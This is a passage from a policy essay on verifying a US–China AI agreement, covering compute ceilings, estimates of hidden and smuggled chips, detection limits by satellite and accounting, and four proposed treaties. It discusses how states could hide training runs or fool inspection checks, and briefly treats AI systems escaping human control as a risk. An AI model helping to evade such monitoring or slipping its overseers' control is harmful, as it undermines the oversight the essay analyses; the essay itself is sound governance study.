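Even so, he expects the trade-off to reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival then demands more access, and the first government grows more worried. AI can make this worse, because software that is better at finding a hidden run is also better at drawing conclusions from harmless-looking records. From reports of when chips were busy or broken, a rival might work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A cautious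 government would also consider what future systems could extract from data its rival had stored. Better monitoring technology could therefore make agreement harder to reach.

This is an argument about what could happen, and the INF talks had the opposite outcome when negotiators found narrower forms of access. But those talks concerned missiles whose secrets would become outdated, so they offer no close parallel to Daley's worry about stored data.

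Daley also draws on Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that technical work can establish what instruments will detect, what evasion would cost and how often false alarms will occur, but not what is "adequate", because that depends on how much of the remaining risk a government will accept. In the deterrence condition, engineers can estimate p, but G and L depend on political judgements about what the rival wants and fears. Two officials who agree that inspectors would catch 70% of hidden projects can still disagree about whether to sign. The dispute over whether a test ban should have three or seven inspections was of this kind.

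For a compute ceiling, governments would have to decide the size of the smallest hidden training run that inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly they must find it. They would also have to agree on how to count a run spread over several companies, and on when better algorithms have made the ceiling obsolete. Opponents could use each of these points against the agreement, as opponents of a complete test ban used the possibility of muffled explosions.

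Coe and Vaynman think scholars have overstated the importance of domestic politics. They argue that hawks can block an agreement only because the other side refuses to allow enough access to satisfy them. They are probably right that full access would leave hawks with few objections. But since no government offers its rival full access, some doubt will always remain, and politicians will decide how much it matters.

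### A leader who expects to win

The deterrence condition concerns whether a government would break an agreement it has signed, but a government that expects to win the race may not want to sign one. Daley accepts that inspection "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, early warning would help the country that is behind and weaken the country that is ahead, which would then have no reason to join even Daley's limited scheme.

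The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, makes the leading country's case against a limit. It argues that China is behind in the most capable general-purpose models and in the hardware to run them, so it would be to China's "net advantage" to slow everyone else down while speeding up itself. If American officials accept this, better inspection will not persuade them, because they object to the limit itself. The Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one, and finds that they do not seem to be.

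The argument depends on the leader being confident that its lead will last, and Vaynman and Volpe doubt that it could be. They expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time, with each unsure how large its lead is or how long it will last. A seven-month lead would be decisive if AI soon began to improve itself very quickly, but it would have little lasting value if the follower could copy each advance within a year. Daley's agreement is most plausible while both governments are unsure which of these is true.

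### What could lower the bar

Fear of losing control of AI could make cheating less attractive. Suppose a secret project would be worth 9 to the cheating state if it worked, but the state would lose 20 if the system escaped its control. With a 10% chance of escape, G falls from 9 to 6.1, and the required chance of timely detection falls only from 90% to 86%. With a 30% chance, G falls to 0.3 and the requirement drops to 23%. Strong concern could therefore make the looser standard good enough.

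This works only if the government tempted to cheat is itself afraid. It might not be, if its leader believes that his own engineers are careful and the rival's are reckless. Fear would also lead governments to set a lower ceiling. A project slightly above a low ceiling could bring a useful advantage with little risk of disaster, which would raise G again.

James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, gives a different reason to think that G is below 9. He doubts that even AI far beyond human ability would let a state escape nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to destroy or block every weapon at the first attempt, with an untested plan. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, or smuggle weapons into the attacker's cities in advance. If he is right, a secret lead in AI would not allow one nuclear power to conquer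 another. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects a decisive advantage has as much reason to cheat as one that is right.

Fearon's view also weakens the case for strict limits between peers, since a smaller prize makes a hidden project less dangerous to the other side. He thinks the greater danger is that AI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, which the United States and China may share an interest in preventing. An agreement based on his argument would look more like nonproliferation aimed at third countries, although he expects AI's many legitimate uses to make it very hard to achieve.

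Governments could also try to raise L. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, proposes penalties that increase in steps, each with a clear trigger, from losing access to new chips or cloud computing, through tariffs and financial restrictions, to a threat of military action in extreme cases. If L rose from 1 to 9 for a peer with a G of 9, the required chance of timely detection would fall from 90% to 50%. But a threat deters a government only as far as the government believes it. If a government thought there was only a one-in-three chance that its rival would carry out the penalty, L would be 3 and the required chance would be 75%. Penalties between the two largest economies would also hurt the country that imposed them.

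Mutual vulnerability could make such threats more credible. Mueller suggests that a state can reassure its rivals by remaining open to punishment, as nuclear powers have done because they cannot stop every missile. Some strategists want to extend this to AI by leaving data centres exposed to attack. The same vulnerability makes false alarms more dangerous, because the mistaken punishment might be an attack. With G and L both at 9 and a 46% chance that a complying state is punished by mistake, the requirement goes back up to 73%.

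Privacy-preserving checks would ease the trade-off by letting a state verify compliance while learning less about anything else. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, is a cryptographic method for showing that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. An owner might use one to prove that a training run stayed below the ceiling without exposing the model. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced the information that leaks from six narrow verification tasks. They have not shown that these protections would hold up across a whole system against a hostile state, which could combine the results with satellite images and information about company hiring and power use.

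The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI computing without the other side's help, which would avoid the trade-off as satellites did for missile silos. In the same recommendations, it calls for tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, which could make China less willing to cooperate.

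Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector that would report only whether a state was complying. Each side would have to believe that the other's spies had not infiltrated it. Iraq had reason to suspect spies among the UN inspectors, and China would presumably remember that.

### A higher floor and a lower ceiling

Inspectors need more access when the countries are peers, because a hidden project could bring a larger gain and the other side has fewer ways to punish it. But peers can also accept less access than a third country can, because the inspectors come from, or may report to, the country best able to exploit what they see. A third country's data centres may also hold secrets, but the balance of power would not change if the United States learned how Brazil runs its computers.

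Arms control has not reliably overcome this. A study from Uppsala University (2026) finds only a partial link between how dangerous a weapon is and how strictly treaties verify limits on it. It concludes that rules for AI are most feasible with less intensive verification, which might mean more reporting and monitoring rather than more intrusive inspections. That is a reasonable forecast of what governments would accept, but it does not show that such rules would deter a peer with a great deal to gain from breaking them.

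The two governments could demand less of each other. Daley's declaration scheme lets both keep building, so each gives up little by joining and gains less by cheating. The governments could also try to slow forbidden projects, for instance by limiting how many chips anyone can gather outside monitored buildings, which would give inspectors more time. For monthly checks to have a 90% chance of catching a project before it pays off, each check needs about a 54% chance of finding it if the project takes three months, but only 17% if it takes a year. Whether that is achievable depends on how many chips a state could hide and how long it would need to train a dangerous model on them.

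## What size of hidden AI project could be detected

Nobody has published a measurement of hidden compute, meaning AI chips that a government has not declared and inspectors do not monitor. Existing estimates draw on sales records, satellite images and court cases, and some are guesses. Most are expressed in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) that could do the same computing.

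### How many chips could escape the count

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million belong to owners in China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but around a million of these, and they treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

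The figures given in "chips" are probably in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a smuggling study by the research group that produced the count, puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That implies a stock of about 22 million, close to the 20.2 million. The number of physical chips would be smaller, since each of the newest chips counts as two or more H100s.

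The upper limit is weaker than it looks, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. A separate catalogue of large data centres, compiled from public sources, gives locations for only 15% of the chips. A government could also build a secret project from chips that its own companies bought openly. The limit of a million would be much stronger once inspectors had seen the chips that American and Chinese companies say they own.

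Export controls are the best real test so far of whether governments can keep track of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press reports, nearly 300,000 in all, discounted the unproven ones, and scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000. The two methods rely on some of the same press reports.

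The least certain input is the share of smuggling that investigators catch. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the assumption is roughly right, American investigators missed most of the diverted chips. Trade records can reveal much smaller flows, however. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. At roughly $31,000 per H100, that is about 430 chips.

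Forecasts of how many chips would escape monitoring under an agreement rest on judgement. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. He guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would stay unmonitored, but says nobody knows. The top of his range is about 2.5% of the current count.

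AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. One branch assumes a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. A supplement to the scenario, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates how much compute China could divert if it began a year before the agreement and did it well. Its 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, and its middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate does not account for the chance that someone later finds the project. The team says that its members had different intuitions and that it remains very uncertain.

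Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have already moved about 3% of the world's stock into China, twice the top of that range. The comparison is imperfect, since inspectors in China would see far more than American customs officers do, and many smuggled chips may run in data centres that China would declare. Still, the estimate is a reason to distrust the low end of the range.

### What satellites and power records can find

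Inspectors could also look for the buildings. An H100 chip needs about a kilowatt of power, so a site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that is unusual on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten combined such facts with other researchers' tests to judge which sites would stand out.

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | If nobody tries to hide it | If someone does |
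|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Satellites find it | Hard to hide, but nobody can rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Satellites mostly find it | Nobody can rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from a hospital or supermarket | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Looks like an ordinary building | Looks like an ordinary building |

The 10,000 figure comes from a single study, in which a program sorted satellite images of buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the program was never tested on data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the detection limit could be lower. Intelligence agencies may also see more than researchers who work from public images.

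Electricity records help less, because factories and cryptocurrency mines can also draw more than 10 MW steadily. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325, though it probably misses many in China. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses also use that much power. Inspectors making 1,000 visits a year could check every known data centre above 10 MW within about 16 months, but they would need 10 to 30 years to check every one above 0.1 MW.

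A project could also use many sites, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that a large training run spread over many small, unregistered sites would be highly unlikely to stay secret. This assumes that inspectors had located most chips at the start and that staff could safely report violations. The conclusion also draws on a simulation that extrapolates beyond the scale anyone has tested, and MIRI gives no probability for the conclusion.

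### An AI counterpart of the significant quantity

The IAEA can define a significant quantity of plutonium by weight because a bomb uses up the material. Chips can be reused after training, so even a small cluster can finish a large run given enough time. An equivalent threshold for AI therefore has to include a deadline. It would be the smallest hidden stock of chips that could finish a dangerous training run before inspectors found it and other governments acted.

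A training run's duration is the number of arithmetic operations it requires (FLOP) divided by the number its chips perform each second. MIRI puts 16 H100s at 15,840 trillion operations a second, or about 10<sup>15</sup> per chip at peak. Chips run well below their peak during training, so suppose each achieves 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, about 40% of peak. Together, 100,000 H100s would then perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, some 25 times what GPT-4 needed, would take them 12.5 million seconds, or 145 days.

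| Hidden H100-equivalents | Where the figure comes from | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Bottom of Scher's guess | 4 years |
| 100,000 | A site that would be hard to conceal | 145 days |
| 500,000 | Top of Scher's guess; assumption in *AI 2040* | 29 days |
| 660,000 | Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China | 22 days |
| 1 million | Koopmanschap and Barten's rough limit | 14 days |
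| 1.5 million | Middle estimate in the *AI 2040* supplement | 10 days |

These times assume that every chip works on the same run, but smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers. A real project would also need time to gather the chips, test its methods and recover from failed attempts, and each of these steps would give inspectors more chances to detect it.

The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of nuclear material within a month to a year, depending on the material. For AI, suppose inspectors make independent checks every month and other governments need three months to agree on a response. Three months is optimistic, given that the United States took years to confront Russia over its banned missile. A project with 10,000 chips would face about 45 checks early enough for governments to respond, and each check would need only a 5% chance of finding it to give a 90% chance overall. With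 100,000 chips, there would be time for only one check, which would need a 90% chance of finding the project. With 500,000 chips, the training run would finish before the first check.

Published estimates of training compute lag behind the models released in 2026, so the largest current runs may use well over 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If they used ten times that much, each training time in the table would be ten times longer, and 500,000 chips would need more than nine months. A hidden project that had to match the frontier would then be easier to detect.

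Several proposed agreements, however, set their ceilings far below the frontier. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four, whose outright bans start at thresholds ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Chips that reach it in a month | In six months | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 960 | 160 | 80 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 9,600 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 96,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
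| 10<sup>27</sup> | 960,000 | 160,000 | 80,000 |

If inspectors and governments together need six months, then with a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or more, satellites could find the relevant site as long as all the chips were in one place and nobody hid it. With the lower ceilings, the site would be too small to recognise.

Breaking a low ceiling is not necessarily dangerous, though, just as a missing gram of plutonium is a violation but too little for a bomb. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, would probably be much weaker with current methods than models anyone can already use. The significant quantity should be based on how much computing makes a model dangerous, and a ceiling set below that amount leaves a safety margin. But nobody knows that amount, and it falls as methods improve.

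### Checking the chips a country declares

Inspectors would spend most of their effort on chips a country has declared, because a forbidden run could take place on those too, for example in a data centre with 50,000 H100s.

The first step is to confirm that the chips are there. Inspectors would count them, check the total against the manufacturer's sales records and leave cameras behind. In a recent case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A count can reveal that chips are missing but not where they went, and Epoch AI allows that none of these may have reached China.

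Next, the owner logs every job the chips run, and the inspectors check that the log accounts for all the computing the site could have done. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. Network taps and power meters would supply the evidence.

Small percentage errors in this accounting can hide a lot of computation. In 30 days, 50,000 H100s can perform about 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the log and the meters disagree by 5%, the unexplained part is 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is above the strictest ceiling in the table but only about 0.5% of the example run. If 1% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were unaccounted for, those 200,000 chips could finish the example run in 72 days. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem at large plutonium plants.

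The inspectors then have to check that the log is accurate by rerunning parts of some declared jobs. If a forbidden run makes up 300 of the logged jobs and the inspectors pick 1% of all the jobs at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one from that run. The chance of detecting the run is lower, because AI computations do not always give exactly the same result twice. Baker and colleagues also list testing for jobs designed to fool such a check as an unsolved problem. The reruns would require the owner to hand over valuable code and data, so both sides would need a computing centre that neither could use to steal them.

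Other checks do not require inspectors to see the work itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast data can move in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions but could not join a large training run efficiently. As a last resort, inspectors could have the chips switched off and confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable fallback and conclude that governments can solve the problem of declared chips. They leave out law, sovereignty, commerce and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which are the main obstacles between two peers.

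| Check | Available today? |
|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras, visits by inspectors | Yes, with access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | Yes, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Switching chips off and checking that they stay off | Yes, at the cost of all legal use |
| Trackers in shipments | In some American shipments, reportedly |
| Limits on data moving between groups of chips | Probably, with small changes to existing equipment |
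| Security features inside chips | Some are common, but not proof against a hostile state |
| Network taps and power analysis | Not yet at the strength an agreement would need |
| Repeating declared jobs | Needs a centre both sides trust, and more research |

The entry on trackers comes from The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*, which cites a Reuters report that American officials have hidden the trackers in packaging and sometimes inside servers.

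Estimates of when the remaining checks will be ready differ. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040*, expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years (*Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that designing and testing one kind of secure monitor that engineers could add to existing chips would take less than two years. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

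The five-year figure is safer to plan on. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that algorithms improve fast, that developers can spread training over many sites and that militaries use the same kind of computing for secret work. They also count the time needed to install the equipment at scale, most of which would still remain after a prototype worked in a laboratory.

### What chip counting misses

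Even a perfect count of chips and the computation they perform would miss much of the research that makes AI more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports an analysis of the new methods behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. At the speed assumed above, eight H100s would perform that much computation in under four days. The paper calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable". The smallest site that satellites reliably find has more than a thousand times as many chips.

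Chip limits would catch more of the later work. Researchers have to test ideas at scale because many that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important methods help much more at large scale. A hidden project with few chips could collect promising ideas but would struggle to learn which ones work at scale. How much a chip shortage slows research is still disputed.

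The paper lists 28 mechanisms to cover research itself, and warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Some have precedents. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and an AI agreement could similarly place auditors in the leading laboratories. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010, offering them 10–30% of the penalties it collects. For AI, the paper suggests adding asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The list also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not shown that they work as a screening tool.

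These measures would be easier to apply while few people can do the work. The paper estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research. It speculates that a ban would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. That estimate is for people who would be breaking the law. But a government running a secret project would be giving the orders, so fear of prison would push researchers to take part.

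AI systems may soon do most of this research. Governments could monitor these systems more closely than they could ethically monitor people, but anyone can copy a model, and small models run on ordinary computers. If a hidden project started with an AI system that could do this research well, watching a few thousand human experts would reveal much less.

Better methods would eventually make chip limits ineffective. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a critic argues that researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that the scenario's plan does nothing to stop them. The project replies that the plan includes serious attempts to slow such progress. Another participant points out that if both governments knew such an algorithm, each could use it in secret, whatever the other's inspectors did. Scott Alexander accepts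 a version of this argument in Astral Codex Ten, saying that agreements between rivals who do not trust each other become impossible once a university department's hardware can train a dangerous model. He expects this within a few decades, but he gives no method for the forecast, which could easily be wrong by many years in either direction.

### Strict or adequate

A strict standard requires inspectors to detect a small quantity within a short deadline and with a known probability. Governments might reach something like it for declared chips after several years of engineering. But none of these estimates gives a chance of detecting hidden chips, and the published ranges for the size of the hidden stock differ by a factor of 150. No calculation would support a claim of 90% confidence that China, or the United States, had no hidden cluster of 10,000 chips. Inspectors would have to rely on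 informed judgement, as the IAEA does for undeclared nuclear plants.

Under the adequate standard, a violation counts only if it would matter before others could respond, which depends on what legal developers are doing in the meantime. In *AI 2040*, both countries keep building, and about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents work on AI research, 200 times the hidden 500,000. Working together, the legal chips could in principle finish the example run in three and a half hours, while the hidden ones would need 29 days. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's calculation that even 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That calculation depends on keeping new methods from reaching the hidden project, and the team also recommends the plan.

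If an agreement froze development instead, legal chips would no longer push the frontier forward, and a hidden project would only need to pass a fixed point. If the frontier stood near 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 500,000 chips could do that in a few weeks. The adequate standard is therefore easier to meet under an agreement that lets both sides advance together, if the worry is that one of them will get ahead. But a 200-to-one advantage does not help if any careless project could lose control of a dangerous model. The strict standard applies to that risk, and today's estimates cannot show that it would be met.

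An agreement would also have to adapt as algorithms improved. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock could only shrink, because chips wear out. But if each year a fifth of the hidden chips failed and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third, the stock would still become 2.4 times as useful every year. A cluster that needed four years for the example run when the agreement began could match the result in about eight months if it started two years later.

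## Proposed AI agreements and whom they would bind

Detailed proposals for AI agreements take three approaches. One would keep advanced AI away from third countries and leave the United States and China to deter each other. Another would put both countries under the same limits, and a third would start with an agreement among American allies. All three rely on control of chips, but they differ on whether China has to consent and what should happen when someone cheats.

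### Threats between the peers, rules for everyone else

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, an AI executive, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argue that if a great power saw a rival building an AI system that could dominate it, it would sabotage the project, perhaps with a covert cyberattack, or bomb the data centre if nothing else worked. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it could keep the peace if governments managed it with care. For instance, rivals would tell each other in advance what would trigger each stage of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and make the work inside them more visible.

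The strategy that the post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* defends would not require the United States or China to accept a ceiling on its own AI. The nonproliferation half of the strategy is for weaker actors. The post argues that powerful nations can deter each other in various ways, but that nobody can reliably deter groups that are not states. Governments would therefore track high-end chips and keep large numbers of them away from terrorists and rogue states. The post argues that every major power would want its rivals to do this, just as the United States wants Russia to keep track of Russian uranium and plutonium.

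This resembles what the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1968, when they agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons before agreeing to any limit on their own. Its main attraction is that it requires little of the United States and China. But tracking chips to prevent theft only requires each government to know where its own chips are. The United States and China could both do that perfectly and still hide chips from each other.

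Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works between the United States and China only if each stays open to attack by the other. Coe and Vaynman found that states turn inspectors away partly because a visit can reveal how to attack them, and under MAIM a government that wants to hide a project has no treaty duty to let them in. The threat of attack must also come before the model is finished, and a rival that depends on its spies may learn of a hidden cluster too late.

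MAIM also faces Fearon's doubt that AI would let a state escape nuclear retaliation. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* calls this a high bar, though it suggests ways a state with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might clear it. The harder it is to escape retaliation, the less reason a government has to risk war by bombing a rival's data centre early, and the less the rival has to fear such an attack.

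### Agreements that leave China until later

Belfield's plan, which includes an "NPT for AI", begins with the United States and its allies. An international AI agency would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, whose members include Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union but not China. Like the IAEA, it would spread the benefits of the technology and check that members follow the rules. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would start by giving every advanced chip an identity number and an entry in a register. Next it would add random audits, then security features in the chips, and finally a link to the agency's inspections.

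The United States and its allies would also build frontier AI together with companies. Belfield argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than a race between companies or national programmes. The plan has five phases, the last of which is "agreements with adversaries".

The chip rule formally applies to every importer, and China could qualify by accepting the agency's inspections. But China would be accepting rules that American allies had written, in return for chips from a coalition that was building the most advanced AI without it. Moscow refused a similar offer in 1946. Third countries would find it harder to refuse. Belfield expected in 2024 that a frontier training run might take 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2030, on tens of millions of chips that would use as much power as a city of a million people. Only a handful of companies could afford that, and a country that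 could not import the chips could not compete.

A harsher strategy drops the offer of membership. Scher and colleagues describe it as racing ahead while slowing opponents, and cite a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as an example. In 2026, Anthropic published a paper on locking in a lead. Nobody in China promises anything under such a strategy, so it needs no inspectors there to detect breaches. It does not address what happens if the lead runs out.

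Scher and colleagues object that nobody yet knows how to keep superintelligence under control, so it would be dangerous whoever built it first. They also doubt that one country can gain much time by stopping alone, and estimate that if the United States did so, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not bind anyone else, another country would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. Third countries therefore matter even in an agreement mostly about the United States and China.

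### One ceiling for everyone

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 applies the same prohibitions to the United States and China as to every other member. No member could train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or use more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train an existing model further. Any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

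These limits are very low. By the authors' figures, 16 H100 chips could perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week, and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> to train. A Chinese inspector could stop an American company from starting a training run one two-thousandth the size of GPT-4's.

Each government would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared buildings, and would update its list at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and continue using existing models. A broken chip would count as working until the treaty's technical body certified its destruction. Military and intelligence sites could admit fewer foreign inspectors in exchange for more automatic checks, although the authors recognise that other members might think this unfair.

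The quantities are as strict as those in nuclear safeguards, but the draft does not specify how likely or how quick detection must be. Each member must be able to verify the others' compliance to its own satisfaction, as in arms control between Washington and Moscow. On the draft's figures, 10,000 hidden chips, the low end of Scher's guess, could pass the 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling in little more than a day, so inspectors would have little chance of catching a first breach as it happened. The ceiling is well below the level the draft treats as dangerous, which leaves some room for late discovery.

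The draft controls supply much as the NPT does. Members could normally buy chips from one another, while outsiders would normally get none. Sales of chip-making machines between members would need the consent of both peers, because a country could build up its factories and then leave the agreement. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and has an unusual legal status. The authors suggest that it could accept the rules without signing, as it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

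All members would face the same ceiling, but they would not have equal votes. The United States and China would be the founding members of an Executive Council, which could add others later. The Council would set policy and amend the treaty by consensus, while members outside it could only make recommendations. A medium-sized training run in France would need American and Chinese approval, but France would have no say over runs in either country. Like the NPT, the agreement would have two tiers, but its privileged members would control the rules instead of being exempt from them.

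Enforcement would begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or if there were no time for them, any member with "credible evidence" could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment without the Council's permission. The Council would review the attack afterwards, and every member would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. It is hard to imagine the United States or China keeping that promise after an attack on its own territory.

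Leaving would require 12 months' notice, four times as long as under the NPT. A departing state would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines, and other members could still use force against it afterwards. A peer that left to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. The paper acknowledges that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, citing North Korea's exit from the NPT. It mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let each peer permanently shut down the other's chips.

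### A ceiling that rises

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, an American president proposes joint regulation to China in the late 2020s, and China agrees. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, both countries begin by declaring their computing infrastructure and pausing all new training. Training resumes after long negotiations, on condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

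The two governments then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together. They pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts, and allow superintelligence only in 2040. They don't pause for longer because they expect any agreement to break down eventually. Astral Codex Ten cites New START and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as examples.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that there would be no global regulator, and that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. The project estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of a new data centre. It expects the two governments to locate about 98.5% of existing chips and, applying the adequate standard, accepts the rest as a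 tolerable risk.

The agreement also has to avoid making a later race worse. If it collapsed after several years of growth, both countries might start a race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as they would otherwise have had. Kokotajlo therefore wants data centres built under the agreement to be destroyed if it collapses. The plan gives each side the means to destroy the other's data centres, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. In the scenario, some Chinese data centres are in Canada and some American ones are in Mongolia, near the rival that would destroy them.

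| | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Weaker states and non-state groups; the peers face only threats | Any importer of advanced chips | All members, under rules the peers control | The peers first, then other countries |
| What is limited | Access to large numbers of chips | Chip imports without certified regulation | Training runs, unmonitored clusters and research | What AI systems can do |
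| Detection standard | Each power's own judgement | Agency certification and audits | Very small quantities, with no set probability | About 98.5% of chips located |
| Enforcement | Sabotage, up to military strikes | Refusal to sell chips | Sanctions, then force by any member | Destruction of the other side's data centres |

### When the peers disagree

In *AI 2040*, a Chinese company finds in 2031 a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators consider it acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also covers the United States.

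*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that this is not a procedure. Agreements usually narrow what the parties can bargain over, but this one leaves everything to their relative strength. Before a government let its rival destroy a growing part of its economy, it would want to know how the two would settle smaller disputes. The critic doubts that the authors could simply add a procedure, because a voting rule that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing, and neither government would give a third country the deciding vote. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would accept a better proposal. The author argued that even without one, open research and mutual vulnerability would be a big improvement on the present.

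Under the draft treaty's procedure, much depends on what happens when two members deadlock. Both must sign off before a training run can start, and companies may use only approved methods in any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Either member could keep a new method off the approved list, so the dispute in the scenario would end in a ban without a phone call. This favours caution but disadvantages the country that developed the method.

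Both peers would have to approve an inspection of a suspected site, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. The idea of such inspections comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives an accused government no such veto. The Council could not find that a peer had cheated unless that peer agreed. If it refused, the other peer could impose its own sanctions, use force or do nothing.

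The draft already caps these inspections at 20 a year in each member's territory. It would help to let each peer use its 20 visits without the other's consent, a small change that would make the rule work much like the INF Treaty's short-notice quota, which also began at 20 a year.

### No clear signal of a breach

Nuclear deterrence works partly because both sides know that radar would reveal a missile launch. The critic of *AI 2040* points out that no equivalent signal would reveal dangerous AI. A government would be relying on experts who often disagree, and its rival, knowing how uncertain their judgment was, might worry that any attack on its data centres had some other motive.

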